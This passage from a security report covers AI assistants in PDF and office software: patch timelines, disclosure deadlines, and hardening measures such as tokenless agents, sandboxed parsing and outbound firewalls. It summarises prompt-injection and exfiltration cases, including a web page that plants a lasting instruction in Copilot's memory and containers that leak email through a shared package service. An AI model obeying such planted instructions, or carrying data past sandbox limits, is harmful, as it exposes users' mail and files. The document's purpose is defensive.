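| ChatMate, weakness inside the sandbox | 10 February 2026 (report) | 19 March 2026 | 37 | Microsoft |
| ChatMate, escape from the sandbox | 10 February 2026 (report) | Mid-April 2026 | About 64 | Microsoft |
| ReLeak, earliest fix | 29 July to 20 August 2026 (reports) | 17 September 2026 | 28 to 50 | Microsoft |
| ReLeak, next fix | Same reports | 11 November 2026 | 83 to 105 | Microsoft |
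| ReLeak, last fix | Same reports | 15 November 2026 | 87 to 109 | Microsoft |
| ChatGPT shared-link flaw | 18 October 2026 (report) | 26 October 2026 | 8 | OpenAI |

The ReLeak figures are ranges because Antipov gives one period for all three reports and doesn't say which fix corresponds to which report. SiliconANGLE (2025) dates the EchoLeak report to January without giving a day.

Help Net Security's *Adobe issues emergency fix for Acrobat Reader flaw exploited in the wild* reports that attackers had used the Acrobat flaw since November 2025, and one sample of the malicious PDF dates from 28 November. Adobe released its fix only four days after Haifei Li published his analysis, but by then attackers had had the flaw for at least 130 days, counting from that sample.

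The other counts start when researchers told the vendor about the flaw, and none of those researchers reported a real attack. These counts measure how long an attacker could have used the flaw after the report. All the counts are minimums, because each flaw existed before anyone reported it or left a trace of using it.

OpenAI fixed its flaw the fastest. According to РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання*, a malicious shared conversation could leak all the private chats of anyone who opened it while logged in to ChatGPT. OpenAI confirmed the problem within three days and fixed it five days later. The faulty code was on OpenAI's own website, so users didn't have to install an update.

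### Fixes in the cloud and fixes on the machine

On 17 September 2026, the date of the earliest ReLeak fix, Microsoft repaired 18 flaws in Azure, Copilot and other cloud services. 三村 (2026) reports in *Microsoft、Azure・Copilotなど18件の脆弱性を修正* that seven of them had the maximum score of 10.0 and that customers had nothing to install. However, customers can't hurry a cloud fix. Until it arrives, they can only switch off the affected feature, if Microsoft lets them.

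Installed software stays vulnerable after the vendor releases a fix, until the user installs it. For Acrobat's September update, JPCERT/CC's *Adobe AcrobatおよびReaderの脆弱性（APSB26-141）に関する注意喚起* (2026), an alert from Japan's computer emergency team, tells users to open the Help menu and check for updates. A clerk is unlikely to notice the difference between the last vulnerable version, 26.002.21900, and the repaired one, 26.002.21901.

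Attackers can also work out what a flaw was from its fix, by comparing the old and new versions of the program to see which code the vendor changed. Childs (2026), in *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, says AI is better at this than at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in closed-source programs. If he is right, the days just after a release are especially dangerous for anyone who hasn't updated. Cloud services are less exposed because outsiders usually can't get copies of the server's code to compare.

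An AI assistant can need both repairs by its vendor and updates by its users. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker use text to give Microsoft 365 Copilot commands and leak information. The affected products included the Copilot apps for Android and iOS, and users of older versions needed to update them. An IT department that assumes Microsoft will fix Copilot without any updates by users could leave the company's phones exposed.

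A fix may also leave in place instructions that an attacker planted earlier. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes CoSnitch, a group of Copilot flaws that the security company Varonis reported in December 2025. One of them let a web page store an instruction in Copilot's permanent memory when the user asked for a summary. Varonis warned that the instruction would remain even after the user changed their password or registered a new device. After a flaw like this, the user or the vendor should clear the agent's memory as well as update the software.

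### What the patch counts mean

Adobe's September 2026 update for Acrobat and Reader fixed 32 flaws, of which Adobe rated 21 critical and 11 important, according to Security NEXT's *「Adobe Acrobat/Reader」にセキュリティ更新* (2026). The same site reported 973 flaws in Microsoft's September updates and 230 in version 153 of Chrome, including a zero-day. These counts can't be used to rank the vendors by safety, because Adobe's covers one product, Chrome's covers one browser release, and Microsoft's covers a large part of what the company sells.

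Microsoft's totals then grew. Childs counted about 1,400 new flaws in October and about 1,090 in November, though he finds the exact number hard to determine and doubts that it still matters. Adobe fixed another 110 in November, none of them in Acrobat.

A flaw normally enters one of these counts after somebody has found it and the vendor has fixed it. A high count therefore means that people and models are finding more flaws and vendors are fixing more of them, but it doesn't show how many remain. Adobe's September update removed most of Acrobat's flaws if there were 40 beforehand, but only a small fraction if there were 4,000.

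The overlap between separate searches would be a better guide to how many flaws a program has. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, and the program had about 100. If only three were the same, the estimate would be 1,000. Both teams are likely to find the easy flaws first, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

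Flaws in open-source software are being found faster than they are fixed. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for them, and by 2 November 2026 it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects. It knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. More may have been patched, since a maintainer can fix a flaw without telling Anthropic. The backlog also matters for commercial programs, which often contain open-source parts. The ChatGPT shared-link flaw, for example, involved MathLive, a library for typing mathematics.

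Attackers are known to use only a small share of these flaws. Hackaday, a technology news site, reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 CVEs published in 2026, of which 1,363 had known attacks. In Microsoft's November release, Childs found one flaw already under attack, an Outlook flaw where the attack begins with a specially crafted message. One case doesn't establish a pattern, but Outlook routinely displays messages from strangers.

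### Shorter disclosure deadlines

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor privately and set a date for publishing the details. This gives the vendor time to write a fix and a reason not to put it off. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, helped make a 90-day deadline the norm.

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* also gave users time to update. If the vendor released a fix within 90 days, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix, so a fix on day 83 meant publication on day 113. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would name the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, but withhold the technical details.

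Project Zero is shortening its disclosure schedule, according to Hackaday. It is dropping the extra 30 days, so it will publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has a fix. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero says language models let attackers find flaws so quickly that defenders may reasonably assume attacks begin on the day of the patch. It now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year.

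Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets similar limits for flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and after 45 days for the rest, or when a patch comes out, if that is earlier. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days.

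Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details, a pause that Project Zero is giving up. Waiting makes sense if attackers still need skill or money to reconstruct a flaw from its patch. If a model can do it in an afternoon, the pause mostly keeps the details from defenders. Childs's comment about AI and patches favours Project Zero's view, but it is one expert's remark, not a measurement.

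Neither policy applied to the researchers in the table. If they had used a strict 30-day deadline, they would have published EchoLeak, both parts of ChatMate and at least two of the three ReLeak flaws before Microsoft had fixed them, leaving its customers with no patch to install. Microsoft might have worked faster under that pressure, but nobody can know whether it would have finished in time.

A long deadline doesn't guarantee secrecy either. In November 2026 the research firm Calif published a serious Java flaw early because the details had leaked. The same thing had happened a month earlier with a flaw in PHP, a language many websites use.

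Faster patching also risks outages. Hackaday cites a Reuters report in which experts and US officials blame rushed patches for a series of outages at airlines, banks and workplaces. A worldwide Microsoft 365 outage in November also began with a fix, but Microsoft had installed that one in July, and it ran without trouble for more than three months. Delaying all updates by a month would not have revealed that fault, and would have given attackers an extra month.

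The strongest models can now find and exploit software flaws themselves, which is why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capabilities in September 2026. An agent beside a document could therefore start an attack itself, as well as be used in someone else's.

### Planning for a flaw nobody has reported

Deadlines don't help while only the attacker knows about a flaw, but a company can set up its software so that the attacker gains little from exploiting it.

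The most useful step is to leave tools and credentials out of the agent's process instead of forbidding their use. While a document is display-only, a host can give the agent a mail-search tool but block its use, or it can start the agent without the tool or the token that opens the mailbox. The clerk sees no difference, but a flaw may bypass the block, whereas an attacker who takes over an agent started without the token has no token to use. After the shared-link flaw, security specialists similarly advised ChatGPT users to open links from unknown sources in a private tab without logging in, РБК-Україна reports. A malicious script might still run there, but it would have no logged-in account to use.

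The host should also parse each file in a separate process that holds only that file and has no network connection. This process passes the text and page images to the rest of the program, and the host shuts it down when the clerk closes the document. Acrobat's Protected Mode does part of this. Separate parsing limits what an attacker's code can reach, but instructions hidden in the text can still reach the agent.

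Something outside the sandbox should block outbound network traffic, because an attacker who breaks the sandbox may also get past any network rule the sandbox enforces itself. On the clerk's machine, the operating system or the company's firewall can do this. For a cloud assistant, only the vendor can, and ReLeak and ChatMate both describe getting data out of a code interpreter that was supposed to have no outside connection.

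Companies should test such a block by trying to send harmless text to an unlisted address, because many blocks don't work. In November 2026 attackers put malicious code into scripts that Optimizely, a website-testing company, supplied to 178 organisations. A strict Content Security Policy would have stopped the main payload. Hackaday, citing Report URI, the firm that found the attack, reports that 68 of the sites had no policy, 50 had one that let the payload through, and 24 had one that blocked it. About two-thirds of the policies that Report URI classified therefore failed to stop it.

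The agent should be off in previews. Someone who selects an attachment in a mail program hasn't yet decided to open it, let alone asked for a summary. If the agent runs anyway, they can expose their mailbox just by moving down a list of attachments.

Finally, the host should switch the agent off when patches are overdue. Adobe checks the reader's entitlement when they click the assistant's button, so it could also check the Acrobat version and refuse old ones. An attacker who controls Acrobat could report a false version, so the company's own device-management software should enforce the rule too. Security NEXT notes that Adobe asked customers to install the September update within about 30 days. That would be a reasonable limit for ordinary flaws, but if attackers are using a flaw, the host should switch the agent off as soon as the vendor announces it.

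This last rule would not have helped during the 134 days of the Acrobat zero-day, because no patch was overdue. The other measures don't depend on anyone knowing about the flaw.

### The invoice in a reworked host

In the earlier example, a flaw in how the clerk's PDF reader handled images let a malicious picture run code in the drawing process, and a flaw in the reader's broker let that code misuse the broker's full permissions. The assistant could search the clerk's mail.

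Suppose the company now changes the host. When the clerk selects the invoice, a preview appears and no agent starts. When the clerk opens it, a new process that can access only that invoice draws the page. If the clerk asks for a summary, the host sends the text to an agent that has no tools and no mail token. The company's firewall lets the PDF reader contact only the servers that provide the assistant and the updates.

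| Flaws present | Original host | Reworked host |
|---|---|---|
| Image flaw | The supplier's code reads this invoice and the other open PDFs | The code reads this invoice, which the supplier wrote |
| Image flaw and broker flaw | It opens the clerk's files and orders a mail search | It opens the clerk's files, but there is no mail search to order and the firewall blocks the supplier's server |
| Both, and a gap in the firewall | No change, since this host had no such firewall rule | It can send the clerk's files to the supplier |

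With the reworked host, the supplier can gain almost nothing from the image flaw. The changes limit the broker flaw less, because the broker can still open the clerk's files. Some of those files may contain saved logins, so an attacker who exploits the broker flaw might reach the mailbox without using the agent.

The company could also reduce the broker's power. The operating system could give the broker permission to open only the file the clerk picked. Acrobat's search across the disk would stop working, and links from one PDF to another might too. That seems a small loss for a machine that mostly displays invoices.

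### When one flaw defeats two layers

In the reworked host, data leaves only if both the sandbox and the firewall fail. Suppose each fails against 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, both fail against

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

or 1% of attacks. Now suppose that the two layers also share a flaw, which defeats them together against 5% of attacks. In the other 95%, they fail independently as before:

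0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

The attacker now succeeds about 6% of the time, six times as often as before. In this illustrative example, the shared flaw accounts for most of the risk.

A third layer with the same weakness would barely help. If it also failed independently against 10% of attacks, the share of attacks getting past all three layers would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. Keeping two layers but halving the shared flaw to 2.5% would reduce that share to about 3.5%. So a company that can make one more improvement should first look for what its existing layers have in common.

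ChatGPT had a shared weakness of this kind. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that OpenAI ran code for different accounts in separate containers without direct internet access. But all the containers could reach one internal service that supplied software packages, and through it they could read notes left by other containers. Researchers at Check Point, a security company, used the service to pass a victim's email to an attacker's session, bypassing both the separation between accounts and the ban on outside connections. OpenAI has since blocked this route.

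A stricter setting can also depend on the code it is supposed to protect against. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a flaw in how ChatGPT previewed web code. The flaw let crafted content bypass Lockdown Mode, which restricts what ChatGPT can do, and send out chat data. OpenAI has patched this flaw too.

For the clerk's company, the most likely shared weakness is a list of trusted addresses. The ReLeak image route used Bing, which Copilot's own page allowed. If the company's firewall also allows every Microsoft address, it will let the same request through and add no protection against it. The firewall needs a shorter list, based on the addresses the PDF reader has to contact. It should also run on a different machine, so that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the reader can't change the firewall's settings.

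### Interim measures and what they cost

Some of these steps resemble the advice that companies received for the Excel flaw, CVE-2026-26144. Action1, which sells patching software, suggested three measures for customers who couldn't install Microsoft's update at once. The same measures would be worth more as permanent settings:

| Advice for the Excel flaw | As a permanent setting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
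| Restrict outbound traffic from Office programs | Allow only the addresses that staff need | Some workbooks stop refreshing data from the web |
| Watch for unusual requests from Excel | The same, with far fewer normal requests to sort through | Staff time |
| Disable or limit Copilot's Agent mode | Keep it off until the clerk asks for an edit | An extra click |

Microsoft disclosed the flaw and released the update for it at the same time, so the advice could help companies only while they waited to install the update.

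The interim advice for the Acrobat zero-day was harder to follow. According to Help Net Security, the researchers suggested that users not open PDFs from untrusted parties, but an accounts clerk has to open invoices from outsiders. The researchers also recommended blocking web traffic labelled "Adobe Synchronizer". This was easy and probably worked against the known samples, but another attack could use a different label. Using a firewall to block every unknown address doesn't depend on identifying the attack.

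Restricting traffic will annoy people who use spreadsheets with live exchange rates or prices. The IT department can add the addresses that supply this data to the list of allowed addresses, but each addition gives an attacker another possible route. A finance team might accept this for two or three data providers. If every department adds its own, the list will soon be too long for anyone to check.

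Switching the agent off for late patches could be the most disruptive measure. Microsoft and Adobe release updates nearly every month. If the IT department takes ten days to test and install them, the agent would be off for about a third of the time under a rule with no grace period. Staff would lose the agent's summaries because of a delay they can't control, and some would paste invoices into a chatbot the company doesn't manage.

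It would be better to switch off the powerful functions first. An agent that can search mail, access files or run code lets an attacker do more with a flaw in the host, so it should stop running when a serious patch is late. The summarising agent can read only the invoice's text, so it can keep working until the 30 days are over. By then Acrobat itself is the bigger problem, and the IT department should block it from opening outside files.

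Some work, such as searching the company's mail, does need the powerful agent. The company can run it in a separate program that has its own short list of addresses and never opens outside attachments. The agent will still read strangers' emails when it searches, unless the company excludes outside messages by default, as Reddy and Gujral recommend.
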